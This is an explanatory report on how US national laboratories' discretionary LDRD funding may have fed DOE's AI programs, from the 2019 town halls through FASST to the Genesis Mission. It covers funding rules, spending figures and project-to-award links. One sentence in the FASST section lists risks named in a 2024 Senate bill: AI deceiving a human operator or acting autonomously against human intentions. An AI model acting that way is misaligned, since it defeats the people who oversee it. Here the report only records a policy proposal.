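# How laboratory discretionary funding (LDRD) fed the US Department of Energy's AI programs, from AI for Science to FASST

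## How LDRD works and what it can pay for

Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) is research that a national laboratory of the US Department of Energy (DOE) chooses for itself and pays for with a charge, usually a few percent, on all the other work done there. Across the department, the charge raised about $1 billion in fiscal 2025, and some of that went to artificial intelligence. DOE has also built up its own AI programs. Its laboratories held town halls on "AI for Science" in 2019, the department proposed an initiative called FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology) in 2024, and the Genesis Mission replaced FASST in November 2025. LDRD may have contributed to these programs, but rules limit how much a laboratory can spend on it, what the money can be used for, and for how long.

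Contractors run 16 of DOE's 17 national laboratories, and DOE runs the National Energy Technology Laboratory itself. Ten laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, belong to the Office of Science, which funds basic research. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The remaining four come under DOE's energy and cleanup offices. Laboratories also work for each other's sponsors. Oak Ridge, for example, did more than $300 million of work for NNSA in 2025.

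Program funding pays for most of this work. Congress appropriates the money, and a DOE office directs it to a stated purpose. For AI, the most important of these offices is Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), the Office of Science program for computing and mathematics. LDRD, by contrast, has no budget line of its own. The laboratory picks the projects, and the sponsors of the laboratory's other work pay for them.

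The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories before DOE existed, allowed them some money for their own staff's ideas, partly to keep good scientists, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). In 1977 Congress put this practice into law, letting laboratories spend a "reasonable amount" of their operating budgets on research that employees suggested. The laboratories used various names for this funding, and the Department of Energy's *Legislative History* records "seed money" as one of them. In 1985 DOE combined these efforts into the Exploratory Research and Development Program. In 1991 it renamed the program LDRD and issued rules for the whole department.

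### The charge and its legal limits

Argonne's figures for fiscal 2025 show how the charge works. The laboratory's cost base was $1,205.70 million, made up of operating and capital equipment costs for DOE work ($1,084.56 million) and for everyone else's work ($121.14 million). The base excludes LDRD itself and any large construction project that has its own budget line. Argonne spent $34.21 million on LDRD, or 2.84% of the base. DOE requires a laboratory to apply one uniform rate to the whole base, according to its *Laboratory, Plant, and Site Directed Research and Development* (2022), so a sponsor with $1 million of work at Argonne paid about $28,400 toward research it did not select.

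A laboratory's LDRD budget therefore depends on how much other work it attracts. The money is pooled, so a fusion program and a Defense Department contract may both help pay for a machine-learning project. A House committee, which called the charge a "tax", complained in its report on the 2004 spending bill that laboratory directors could pool defense and non-defense appropriations "at will". Each laboratory reviews its projects for relevance to three broad groups of customers (defense, non-defense and homeland security) and confirms that each group benefits at least as much as it contributes. But the review covers only these broad groups, and nobody can trace a particular AI project to the appropriation that paid for it.

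Congress limits how much DOE's contractor-run laboratories can spend on LDRD. Under the general rule, now in the U.S. Code as *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025), the Secretary of Energy may authorize up to 6% of the funds that DOE provides to these laboratories. A separate rule, *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025), requires that the three NNSA laboratories receive between 5% and 7% of their DOE national security funding for LDRD. The other laboratories have no minimum. Under *Charges to individual program, project, or activity* (2025), DOE also may not charge any single program more than the statutory maximum.

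The ceiling on LDRD spending was 4% in fiscal 2000, 6% from 2001, 8% from 2006 and 6% again from 2014. The rise to 8% mostly offset an accounting change. Congress wanted LDRD projects to carry overhead charges like any other work, and raised the ceiling so that the research itself would not shrink. Later laws reversed the accounting change, and laboratories may no longer charge LDRD projects for general and administrative overhead, so an LDRD dollar pays for somewhat more research than a program dollar.

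A newer restriction applies specifically to AI. The U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025) limits NNSA, from fiscal 2026, to spending its money on AI research, AI programs and the computers that support them only for its nuclear security missions. Congress left other parts of DOE free to set up a national security AI program. The provision does not mention LDRD, and it is not clear how it applies to a pool that mixes NNSA's money with other sponsors'. It came too late to affect anything LDRD contributed to the town halls or to FASST.

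### Where the money went in 2025

In fiscal 2025 the 17 laboratories ran 2,648 LDRD projects that cost a total of $1.01 billion, or 4.25% of their combined cost base. The table uses figures the Department of Energy reported to Congress. The shares and the row for the other laboratories are calculated from those figures.

| Laboratory | Cost base ($ million) | LDRD ($ million) | Rate | Share of all LDRD | Projects |
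|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 4,842.66 | 265.38 | 5.48% | 26.4% | 536 |
| Los Alamos | 4,101.39 | 227.31 | 5.54% | 22.6% | 443 |
| Livermore | 2,985.65 | 176.78 | 5.92% | 17.6% | 247 |
| Oak Ridge | 2,127.09 | 65.35 | 3.07% | 6.5% | 217 |
| Argonne | 1,205.70 | 34.21 | 2.84% | 3.4% | 191 |
| Berkeley | 1,208.20 | 29.33 | 2.43% | 2.9% | 121 |
| Other eleven | 7,216.45 | 208.48 | 2.89% | 20.7% | 893 |
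| All 17 | 23,687.14 | 1,006.84 | 4.25% | 100% | 2,648 |

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia spent about two thirds of the total because they account for half of the cost base and have higher rates. At Argonne's rate, they would have spent about $340 million instead of $669 million. Their projects were also larger, at roughly $550,000 each for the year, compared with $240,000 at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley.

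Those last three laboratories ran the 2019 town halls, and together they spent about $129 million on LDRD, or 13% of the total. The law allowed them to spend more. At the 6% ceiling, Argonne could have spent about $72 million, more than double its actual spending, and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, also an Office of Science laboratory, charged 5.90%. So most LDRD money is spent at the weapons laboratories, while the laboratories most closely tied to the start of AI for Science have modest sums. Those sums could still have had a large effect, since a few hundred thousand dollars can support a small team while it tries out a method, but the amount of money alone is less likely to explain it.

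DOE does not tell Congress how much of the $1 billion went to AI. It reports costs by laboratory, not by subject, and lists project titles separately. The laboratories' own reports do not provide the figure either. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) divides its $65.5 million among six subprograms. The largest, at $47.1 million, covers twelve research initiatives, including one called Artificial Intelligence. The laboratory publishes no separate cost for that initiative, and other initiatives also involve AI, such as those on automated experiments, neutron data and enzyme design.

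Counting AI projects by title would run into the same problem. Argonne National Laboratory's *2025 LDRD Annual Report* (2026) lists at least eight projects with foundation models in their titles. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, so these are plainly AI projects. But the report also lists an AI-driven control system for X-ray optics and a study of bioplastic packaging that uses machine learning among other methods. People could disagree about whether to count those as AI spending. The only firm figure for the three town-hall laboratories' LDRD spending on AI in 2025 is an upper bound of $129 million, their total LDRD spending in all fields that year.

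### What a project may and may not do

The Department of Energy (DOE) rewrote its rules for LDRD in August 2026, in Order 413.2D, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development*. Projects must be in "forefront areas" of science and technology relevant to DOE's missions. They may be basic research, applied research or experimental development, and a significant number should come from individual researchers or small teams. Projects are normally relatively small and last no more than 36 months.

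The prohibitions matter more for judging whether LDRD seeded a later DOE program, meaning that early LDRD spending produced people, tools, results or plans that the program took up. A laboratory may not use LDRD to replace or increase the funding of a specific task that DOE or another customer already pays for. It also may not start an LDRD project that will need other money to reach its technical goals, unless legislation provides for this or the project is part of a cooperative agreement or other technology-transfer arrangement. LDRD cannot pay for line-item construction, and it can pay for general-purpose equipment only if a project clearly needs the item and the laboratory has none readily available. A laboratory could hardly buy a leading supercomputer on those terms, so LDRD can pay people to develop a method, but program funding has to pay for the largest machines that run it.

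If an Argonne team spent three years of LDRD funding on a model that predicts how battery materials degrade, the laboratory would not normally keep paying after 36 months, even if the model worked. No DOE office would be waiting to finish the job, because the project had to be able to reach its goals on LDRD money alone. If ASCR wanted a version ten times the size, LDRD could not add to ASCR's budget for it. The larger version would have to be a new project outside LDRD, with its own proposal and funding.

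Argonne National Laboratory likewise says its LDRD program supports ideas until they are developed enough "to pursue support through normal programmatic channels". One part of the program, called Swift, pays for projects of up to a year, some of them aimed at a particular funding opportunity. Those projects are a deliberate attempt to turn discretionary money into program money, and they respond to priorities that a sponsor has already set. Oak Ridge also chose its 2025 initiatives to fit the laboratory's plan and "emerging sponsor needs". An LDRD project that starts a year before a program award can therefore have been started because researchers knew the program was coming.

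The gap between the two projects also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A laboratory must file a report with DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information when an LDRD project ends, so finished projects usually leave a public record unless classified. But the order does not require the later program award to name the LDRD project that preceded it.

### Who approves a project

Nearly all the LDRD work that could have fed DOE's AI programs up to the launch of the Genesis Mission took place under the previous DOE order, 413.2C, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2015), which DOE amended in 2018. Under that order, DOE reviewed each proposed project and had to concur before work began. The 2006 version, *DOE O 413.2B*, already required the department's site offices to review every project each year, before it started or continued.

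Order 413.2D drops the requirement. The site office now authorizes a laboratory's LDRD program as a whole, and the laboratory submits a program plan for approval at least every five years, or sooner if it significantly changes how it selects projects. The change is part of a wider revision of the rules for laboratories. DOE said in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) that it wanted to remove "outdated and duplicative" requirements and give scientists more time for research. A laboratory's contract may still bind it to the old order until a contracting officer amends the contract.

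The older rule is the relevant one for the history of AI at DOE. The laboratories chose their AI projects, but federal officials saw each proposal before any money went out, so the department already knew about this work when it began to plan AI programs. But concurrence was meant to ensure that a project complied with DOE policy, and a site office could concur without any view on whether the idea deserved a national program.

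### Three kinds of link

People who say that LDRD "seeded" a program can mean different things, which require different evidence. The most concrete meaning is that a DOE program funded a line of work after an LDRD project on it ended. To establish this, the project and the later award should share investigators and a technical aim, or someone in a position to know should connect them on the record. Finding an LDRD project on language models and a later program on language models at the same laboratory is not enough. Even a well-documented link doesn't prove that the LDRD project led to the award, since the program might have funded the work anyway.

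In a capability link, a later program uses what an LDRD project left behind, such as trained staff, software or a cleaned-up data set. Some LDRD money is meant to build these capabilities. In 2025 Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent $1.7 million of its LDRD on research by strategic hires, new staff whose skills the laboratory judged critical, and another $3.6 million on fellowships for early-career scientists. A capability can serve a program that nobody had in mind when the project began, so this kind of link may well be more common than the first. It is also harder to trace, because a researcher who joined a laboratory on LDRD money may have worked on several program-funded projects since, and all of them helped build the skills that a new AI program uses.

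The third is a planning link, in which ideas or authors move from LDRD projects into the documents DOE uses to argue for a program. A scientist might lead an LDRD project on AI for materials, write the materials chapter of a town-hall report two years later, and see its recommendations reappear in a budget request. Neither money nor software has to pass from one project to the next. Overlap between LDRD investigators and report authors is easy to check, but it is weak evidence on its own, because DOE invites senior scientists to write these chapters, and senior scientists at the laboratories tend to have held LDRD money at some point, regardless of what they later proposed.

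## The planning record from the 2019 town halls to FASST and the Genesis Mission

If LDRD projects shaped DOE's AI programs through planning, the planning documents may show it, because laboratory scientists wrote many of them and could have cited their own LDRD work. The record runs from four meetings in 2019 to a presidential order in 2025.

### The 2019 town halls

Between July and October 2019, the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley laboratories held four town halls on AI for Science, one at each laboratory and one in Washington, DC. More than 1,000 scientists and engineers took part. The laboratories wanted "ideas for the next big thing", and the organizers modeled the meetings on the 2007 town halls about exascale computers, machines that can do a quintillion calculations a second. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Science Town Halls* (2019), a slide deck for ASCR's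 advisory committee, the 2007 meetings led to more than ten workshops and eventually to the Exascale Computing Project, DOE's $1.8 billion program to prepare software and technology for its first exascale machines.

So the town halls were planned with a large program in mind from the start. Each lasted about a day and a half, with half a day on scientific fields and half a day on shared needs such as software, data and hardware. Working groups had to name a problem, explain why it mattered, and estimate the data, computing and years it would take. At Berkeley, for example, the cosmology group proposed using AI to reconstruct the history of the visible universe from the Big Bang to today. It expected this to take ten years and roughly 100 exascale-class simulations. An LDRD team might have tested one piece of such a plan, but the working groups were asked for ideas that only program funding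 could support in full.

The laboratories organized the meetings, but leaders of the Office of Science opened the Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Washington sessions, and Congressman Bill Foster opened the one at Argonne. The slides also cite DOE's new Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office and a White House executive order on AI. The department therefore had reasons other than the findings of LDRD projects to plan for AI.

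### The 2020 report

The town halls produced Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science*, a 16-chapter report published in 2020. Its co-chairs were Rick Stevens of Argonne, Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley, all associate laboratory directors. All but two of the chapter leads worked at those three laboratories. The others came from Livermore and from General Atomics, a company that runs a fusion facility for DOE.

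The report's conclusions propose working with industry on two roadmaps. One, called "Instrument-to-Edge", would develop common AI tools for designing, steering and operating experiments and infrastructure, with some of the computing done next to the instruments. The other would adapt DOE's leading supercomputers and data systems to AI. According to the conclusions, leadership in AI would require an integrated set of programs in applications, software, mathematical foundations and hardware. The conclusions describe the report as "not a detailed implementation plan" and set no budget.

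LDRD does not appear in the executive summary, the introduction, the conclusions or the list of abbreviations. The conclusions recommend developing AI services through DOE's existing "programmatic approaches", such as SciDAC (Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing), a long-running Office of Science program that pairs computing experts with other scientists. The closest thing to a reference to LDRD is the executive summary's mention of "the number of spontaneous AI projects throughout every scientific discipline". LDRD may well have funded some of those projects, but program funding also pays for exploratory work, and the summary does not list their funding sources.

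It is also unclear who paid for the meetings. The federal catalog entry for Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science* lists DOE and the three host laboratories as sponsors of the report. The only contract number it gives covers nearly all of Argonne's work, so it doesn't show whether the laboratories used overhead, program funding or something else.

Stevens (2024) recalled in the slides *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* that ASCR's advisory committee recommended a major AI for Science program later in 2020. Taylor (2023) reported in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* that DOE was still in the early stages of planning a program on that scale in August 2023. The House and Senate were then proposing to cut ASCR's regular budget by 5%, to just over $1 billion for fiscal 2024. That budget has to cover supercomputers, networks and mathematics as well as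 AI.

DOE did fund AI in the meantime. The Exascale Computing Project, for instance, included two large machine-learning efforts, ExaLearn and CANDLE. Laboratory staff could therefore gain experience with large-scale AI on program money as well as through LDRD. A scientist who brought that experience to a 2022 planning meeting might never have held an LDRD project on AI.

### The 2022 workshops and the pitch to Congress

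The laboratories held a second round of workshops in 2022, this time guided by both the Office of Science and NNSA. The program committee had one member from each of six laboratories: the three earlier hosts plus Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The last three are the weapons laboratories, which spend most of the LDRD money and had not helped lead the first round of planning.

The resulting report, Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, came out in 2023. The 2020 report had mostly followed scientific fields and types of infrastructure. The new one began with six ways of using AI that could serve many fields:

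- Foundation models could bring together what scientists know about a question, such as how clouds affect the climate.
- Surrogate models could imitate slow simulations, for example of the oceans, at a fraction of the computing cost.
- Property inference and inverse design could predict how a material will behave, or find a material with the properties that a designer wants.
- AI could help design and control complex engineered systems such as particle accelerators and reactors.
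- Autonomous discovery would combine AI with robots that make and test materials.
- AI could write, translate and improve scientific software.

The 2020 report already featured surrogate models and self-driving laboratories prominently. The 2023 report gave foundation models their own chapter. According to its executive summary, the subject had become urgent because companies had released powerful language models to the public while the report was being prepared, other countries were building fast supercomputers, and industry was hiring AI staff away from the laboratories.

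The Exascale Computing Project was also about to end, and ASCR's advisory committee warned that uncertainty about what would come next was "generating much anxiety" among its staff. Taylor reported that the laboratories had designed the AI initiative partly as a follow-on. Stevens told the committee that the initiative "could be several times or more the scale" of the exascale project. He had taken part in a briefing for the whole Senate that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized in July 2023.

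Stevens hoped for a special appropriation as early as fiscal 2024. Dan Reed, who chaired the advisory committee, agreed that Congress would have to provide the money outside the regular budget, because spending caps left almost no room for growth. The laboratories had strong reasons to seek a new program in 2023, whatever their LDRD projects had produced. A $1.8 billion program was ending, its staff might leave, and ChatGPT had put AI on the Senate's agenda. LDRD could still have helped supply the technical ideas.

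### FASST

DOE announced FASST in May 2024. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry" (Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*). The president's budget request included $455 million. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies called that a starting point and said FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

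In July 2024, the Department of Energy (DOE) published a roadmap that aimed to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with its 17 laboratories and outside partners (*DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security*, 2024). DOE planned to turn the data from its research facilities into a form suitable for training AI, build more energy-efficient AI supercomputers, use them to develop foundation models, and adapt those models to tasks such as finding battery materials or running the electric grid.

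In May 2024, Stevens proposed yearly targets for FASST. An AI exaflop here is a quintillion calculations a second at the reduced precision that AI can use.

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models for specific fields | Applications | Computing (AI exaflops) | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
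| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The slides also called for the equivalent of 2,000 full-time staff and sketched a five-year effort to prepare 1,000 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word, part of a word, or a similar small unit of other data). By Stevens's figures, companies had trained GPT-4 and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens each. Stevens argued that much of the work would be engineering on a fixed schedule and needed a formal project to manage it, because late data would delay everything else. LDRD projects, by contrast, are small and exploratory.

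#### Safe and trustworthy AI

DOE presented FASST as a way to study AI's risks as well as use AI. In the July announcement, it promised insight into the properties of large AI systems and work on their safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy. NNSA was already testing models for dangerous capabilities under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Stevens wanted DOE's models to resist manipulation, give reproducible results, obey the laws of physics where required and explain their reasoning. But the slides list how to assess a model's scientific knowledge and how to detect new capabilities as open questions.

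The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), introduced by Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski in July 2024, proposed a more detailed safety program. It would have required DOE to classify AI risks and work to reduce them. The risks included AI systems helping someone produce nuclear weapons information or malware, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously against human intentions. The bill also called for research on alignment, which it defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions.

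#### The bill and its fate

The bill would have established FASST in law, with the same four parts as DOE's roadmap. It would have authorized $12 billion over five years, or $2.4 billion a year. The annual amount was more than twice what all the laboratories spent on LDRD in fiscal 2025. DOE would have had to set up at least eight AI centers at national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year. It would also have had to hire and train at least 500 researchers.

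Even if the bill had passed, FASST would have needed a separate appropriation. In November 2024 the Senate energy committee reported a revised version of the bill. The text published by the U.S. Congress kept the FASST program and the eight centers but dropped both the $2.4 billion authorization and the minimum funding for each center. The bill was placed on the Senate calendar on November 21 and got no further. FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), lists no votes on it.

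In September 2024, DOE was still seeking public comments on how FASST should use its laboratories and work with outside partners, with a deadline of November 11. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), published in December, extended the deadline to February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest". The notice still called FASST a "proposed" initiative, and the new deadline fell after the Biden administration had left office. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood noted that FASST had no funding as of November 2024 and later recorded that the Genesis Mission had replaced it. FASST therefore never became the funded program its planners had wanted, although DOE could still use its ideas.

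### Continuity and the missing link to LDRD

The same people took part in much of this planning. Stevens helped lead both rounds of meetings, pitched the initiative to Congress and then argued for FASST. Nine of the 39 key contributors listed in the 2023 report had also led chapters of the 2020 report. The ideas carried over too. In the slides on FASST, Stevens presented the 2019 and 2022 meetings as the groundwork for the initiative. The Senate bill required DOE's strategic plan to be consistent with the 2023 laboratory report, which is good evidence that laboratory scientists influenced the legislation.

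There is no comparable evidence for LDRD, which neither Stevens's slides nor the Senate bill mentions. The executive summary of the 2023 report credits earlier investments in the Exascale Computing Project, SciDAC, NNSA's computing program for nuclear weapons and DOE's research network, all of which are programs with their own funding. The bill's findings say that DOE's existing AI capabilities will "underpin and jumpstart" a central program, but not how DOE paid for those capabilities. Stevens mentioned "multiple early efforts" at the laboratories to build scientific foundation models, but did not name a source of funds.

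This omission is only weak evidence against a role for LDRD. The planners were asking Congress for money, so they had good reason to cite large programs that Congress already knew and little reason to mention a charge that a House committee had once called a "tax". A planner may also have learned about a method in an LDRD project and recommended it years later without remembering who had funded the project. The documents show that people and ideas moved from the town halls to FASST, but they cannot show that LDRD caused either the planning or the programs.

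### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). The energy secretary carries out the mission within DOE, and the president's science and technology adviser provides general leadership and coordinates with other agencies, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*.

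Like FASST, the Genesis Mission uses the national laboratories' computers and data to develop AI for science, energy and national security. It is to combine these resources into a single system, the American Science and Security Platform. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) reported that the data would include open data, results of federally funded research and proprietary data. DOE has invited teams to apply AI to a set of national science and technology challenges.

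Genesis puts more weight on automated experiments. The University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025) highlights the order's plan for a "closed-loop" experimentation platform, in which AI proposes an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the results help the AI choose the next one. The 2020 report had described "self-driving" laboratories that would work this way, and autonomous discovery was one of the six areas in the 2023 report. The similarity suggests that the laboratories' earlier planning influenced Genesis, but it is weaker evidence than the clause in the Senate bill, because by 2025 researchers in universities and companies were pursuing the same idea.

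FASST's supporters had sought a law authorizing billions of dollars, whereas the Genesis Mission began with an executive order, which can direct DOE's work but cannot appropriate money. In December 2025, DOE announced $320 million for the mission, about an eighth of what the Manchin-Murkowski bill would have authorized for a single year and a little under a third of what the laboratories spent on LDRD in fiscal 2025. Reports in October 2026 put the number of projects at 297.

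## What project and award records show

Project lists and award announcements sometimes name the source of earlier funding, which the planning documents rarely do. These records can show a capability link, or a money link, in which a DOE program funds work that LDRD started. A link is graded "documented" if a record, or someone in a position to know, connects the LDRD work to the later program. It is "plausible" if the work and the program share people and a similar aim but nobody has publicly connected them. If they share only a subject, the link is graded "not found".

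### Oak Ridge's AI Initiative and the 2024 awards

Oak Ridge pays for its AI Initiative with LDRD money. The initiative supports research on secure, trustworthy and energy-efficient AI for scientific discovery, the control of complex systems, the automation of experimental facilities, and national security. Prasanna Balaprakash, the laboratory's director of AI programs, leads it.

In 2024 the Office of Science made awards for "Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Science". According to insideHPC's *DOE Announces $68M for AI for Scientific Research*, the projects were to develop foundation models for computational science, laboratory automation and scientific programming, and also privacy-preserving training methods and energy-efficient algorithms and hardware. Oak Ridge led or co-led six projects, which together covered all five areas of the call. Friends of ORNL (2024), a group that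 supports the laboratory, reprinted the list.

| Project | Oak Ridge lead | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Durban | Keita Teranishi | AI that helps scientific software run well on different supercomputers |
| ENGAGE | Thomas Potok | Energy-efficient learning from graphs (networks of connected data) |
| DyGenAI | Guannan Zhang | Generative AI to predict and control complex systems |
| SciGPT | Prasanna Balaprakash | A foundation model for scientific machine learning |
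| Productive AI-Assisted HPC Software Ecosystem | William Godoy | Language models for supercomputer programming |
| Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Science | Olivera Kotevska | Training models across institutions without pooling their data |

Balaprakash linked several of the six awards to LDRD in the release from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which Quality Digest reprinted: "Several of the projects have been supported by ORNL's AI Initiative". Balaprakash had an interest in crediting the initiative, but was well placed to know what it had paid for. Balaprakash didn't say when the support came. Labs cannot use LDRD to top up a task that DOE already funds, so the support presumably came before the awards or went to separate tasks.

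Balaprakash did not name the projects, and the laboratory's LDRD report for 2025 does not identify them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists six AI Initiative projects that ended between October 2024 and September 2025. Three concern cybersecurity, and the others concern AI assurance, weaknesses in AI models, and materials discovery. None of the summaries mentions a later program award. This is not surprising, since LDRD work that helped win a 2024 award may well have ended earlier. The best candidate by subject is a small LDRD project on federated learning in Kotevska's division, but it belonged to the laboratory's Seed Program, not the AI Initiative. (Anyone trying to match the investigators should avoid Quality Digest's list, which pairs all six with the wrong projects.)

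#### The size of the awards

Oak Ridge gave the total for the round's 43 awards as $67 million, while the Department of Energy (DOE) gave it as $68 million. Rounding could account for the difference, but neither organization has explained it. DOE's figure is the better one to use, though only $20 million of it came from fiscal 2024 money and the rest depended on future appropriations. The 43 awards made up 11 projects, most of them shared between institutions. Oak Ridge had a leading part in more than half of these projects, although Ballard (2024), in *ORNL part of a $67 million set of awards for AI-related projects*, described its share as six of 43 projects.

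The average award was about $1.6 million over up to three years. At Oak Ridge's 2025 average of about $300,000 a year, a three-year LDRD project would cost about $900,000. So LDRD could support a research team at a scale not far below a single institution's program award.

LDRD probably helped Oak Ridge compete for the DOE awards, but it is less likely to have led DOE to issue the call. DOE said the awards extended work that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had assigned to the department, including tools for building scientific foundation models and privacy-preserving methods. Godoy recalled that many colleagues at the national laboratories began looking into language models shortly after ChatGPT's release.

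Federal programs also supported LDRD projects. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*, six projects won computing time from NAIRR, a federal pilot program for AI researchers, and INCITE, which allocates time on DOE's supercomputers. The teams could pay staff with LDRD money and train their models on program-funded machines.

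### INTERSECT and self-driving experiments

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) launched a second LDRD initiative, the Interconnected Science Ecosystem (INTERSECT), in 2022. Rob Moore, one of its leaders, said in *ORNL's INTERSECT initiative creates a shared ecosystem for autonomous science* that it began as an attempt to connect instruments in different laboratories. The researchers then realized that self-driving laboratories would need the same connections.

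One INTERSECT team used simulations to control a 3D printer for metal parts. Before printing, the team used them to choose settings for each layer, such as the laser power and the pause between layers. During printing, infrared cameras measured the part's surface temperature. The software combined these measurements with a simulation that ran faster than the printing, tried several settings for the next layers, and sent the best to the printer. The team demonstrated the system at the Spallation Neutron Source, a DOE facility where scientists use neutrons to look inside materials.

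INTERSECT's software can also be used in different fields. Moore said that the code for steering an electron microscope also steered a neutron beam, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Creating the lab of the future*. The initiative's leaders described a seven-to-ten-year vision, far longer than the 36 months an LDRD project normally gets. A laboratory can thus build a capability over many years by funding a series of short projects, each with its own goals.

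Oak Ridge National Laboratory says INTERSECT's LDRD money funded a software architecture for autonomous experiments. During that work, the researchers coordinated their design with the architecture of at least one DOE program, the Integrated Research Infrastructure, which aims to connect experimental facilities with supercomputers. This coordination does not establish that DOE adopted any of INTERSECT's designs.

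The most promising link to a later award is Rafael Ferreira da Silva, one of 19 people named on an INTERSECT project to run experiments across several facilities. The team wanted an instrument, nearby computers and a supercomputer to work as one automated system, and it connected Oak Ridge's supercomputing center to INTERSECT's software. The project ended in fiscal 2025. The Department of Energy later listed Ferreira da Silva as leader of "A Testbed for Multi-Agent Autonomous Science: From Lab Bench to Supercomputer", among its selections for $87 million in AI funding.

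A link between the two projects is plausible but undocumented. The timing is consistent with one, and the titles suggest a similar aim, but the case depends on one shared name and the award's title, and neither record mentions the other project. A description of the testbed that named INTERSECT's software would confirm the link.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory claims more broadly that INTERSECT and the research built on it position the laboratory for a leading role in the Genesis Mission. The laboratory now leads nine Genesis projects and contributes to 32 others. Its *AI-driven projects for national scientific challenges* describes one of the nine, which will combine supercomputing tools with the design of robotic systems. That project could easily draw on INTERSECT, but the description does not mention LDRD. It is plausible that Genesis draws on capabilities developed through INTERSECT,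 but no funding link to any particular Genesis project was found.

### Argonne's Swift track and AI projects

Argonne's Swift track funds researchers for up to one year to prepare for a particular funding call or explore an idea before writing a full proposal. For example, if DOE planned a call for AI models of the electric grid, an Argonne team could use Swift money to test a small model on public grid data and include the results in its proposal. If the proposal won, the DOE program would pay for the larger model as a new project.

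Swift's purpose is documented, but nobody can calculate how many of its projects led to awards, because Argonne National Laboratory does not mark the Swift projects in its 2025 project table or name the funding calls they were aimed at.

Among the first 119 projects in the table, through number 2025-0490, 33 have titles that name AI, machine learning, neural networks, generative models, language models or foundation models. This is a rough count of AI projects and a minimum for the year. It leaves out a self-driving laboratory for biology, whose title uses none of these terms, and includes the bioplastic packaging study.

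Twenty-four of the 33 projects began and ended in fiscal 2025, so they were short enough to have been Swift projects. Some probably came from other parts of Argonne's LDRD program, which also fund small projects. One of the 24, led by Angel Yanguas-Gil, aimed to design and benchmark AI agents for finding materials that can remove particular ions from water. A team could use such a benchmark in a proposal for a larger system, but the table records no later award.

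#### AI risk and assurance

Duane Verner led another short project, SAFER-AI ("Strategic Assessment Framework for Evaluating Risks in Artificial Intelligence Innovation"). No title on DOE's $87 million list is similar enough to suggest a successor.

Oak Ridge's project on AI assurance, which means explaining a model's predictions and estimating their uncertainty, left a more detailed record. The team applied these methods to reservoir inflow forecasts up to 30 days ahead, which hydropower operators need. It also built a foundation model for weather and land simulations and scaled it to 65,536 processors on the Frontier supercomputer. In a separate test, a flood model correctly classified 92% of river floods and 93% of storm surges, but only 80% of the smaller, low-frequency surges.

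The Genesis Mission has a challenge on predicting the water available for energy, and Oak Ridge includes water forecasting among its Genesis work. The subjects match closely, but no available record connects the people or the software. Balaprakash was on the team for another Oak Ridge project, on weaknesses in AI models, but the laboratory restricted the results as controlled information, so the public record may never be enough to establish a link.

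#### Checking Argonne's awards

DOE's $87 million list names six Argonne researchers as leaders of projects or of Argonne's part in them, but none of the six led any of those first 119 LDRD projects. The closest match in subject is the self-driving biology laboratory, led by Christopher Henry. Argonne is also one of four DOE laboratories building autonomous laboratories for biology through OPAL, and Rick Stevens leads Argonne's part.

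This check could easily miss a real link. The LDRD table covers projects that had just ended and lists only the lead investigator. A researcher who won an award in 2025 might have had LDRD funding in 2021 or been a junior member of someone else's LDRD team. The 2025 records show no link for these awards, but earlier LDRD reports could show one.

### AuroraGPT and the Trillion Parameter Consortium

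AuroraGPT is Argonne's project to build foundation models for science. Stevens leads it with Ian Foster, also of Argonne. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes the project as a pilot for the kind of models that DOE's AI for Science planning had called for and FASST envisioned. The laboratory could therefore start on part of that agenda even though FASST never got its own funding.

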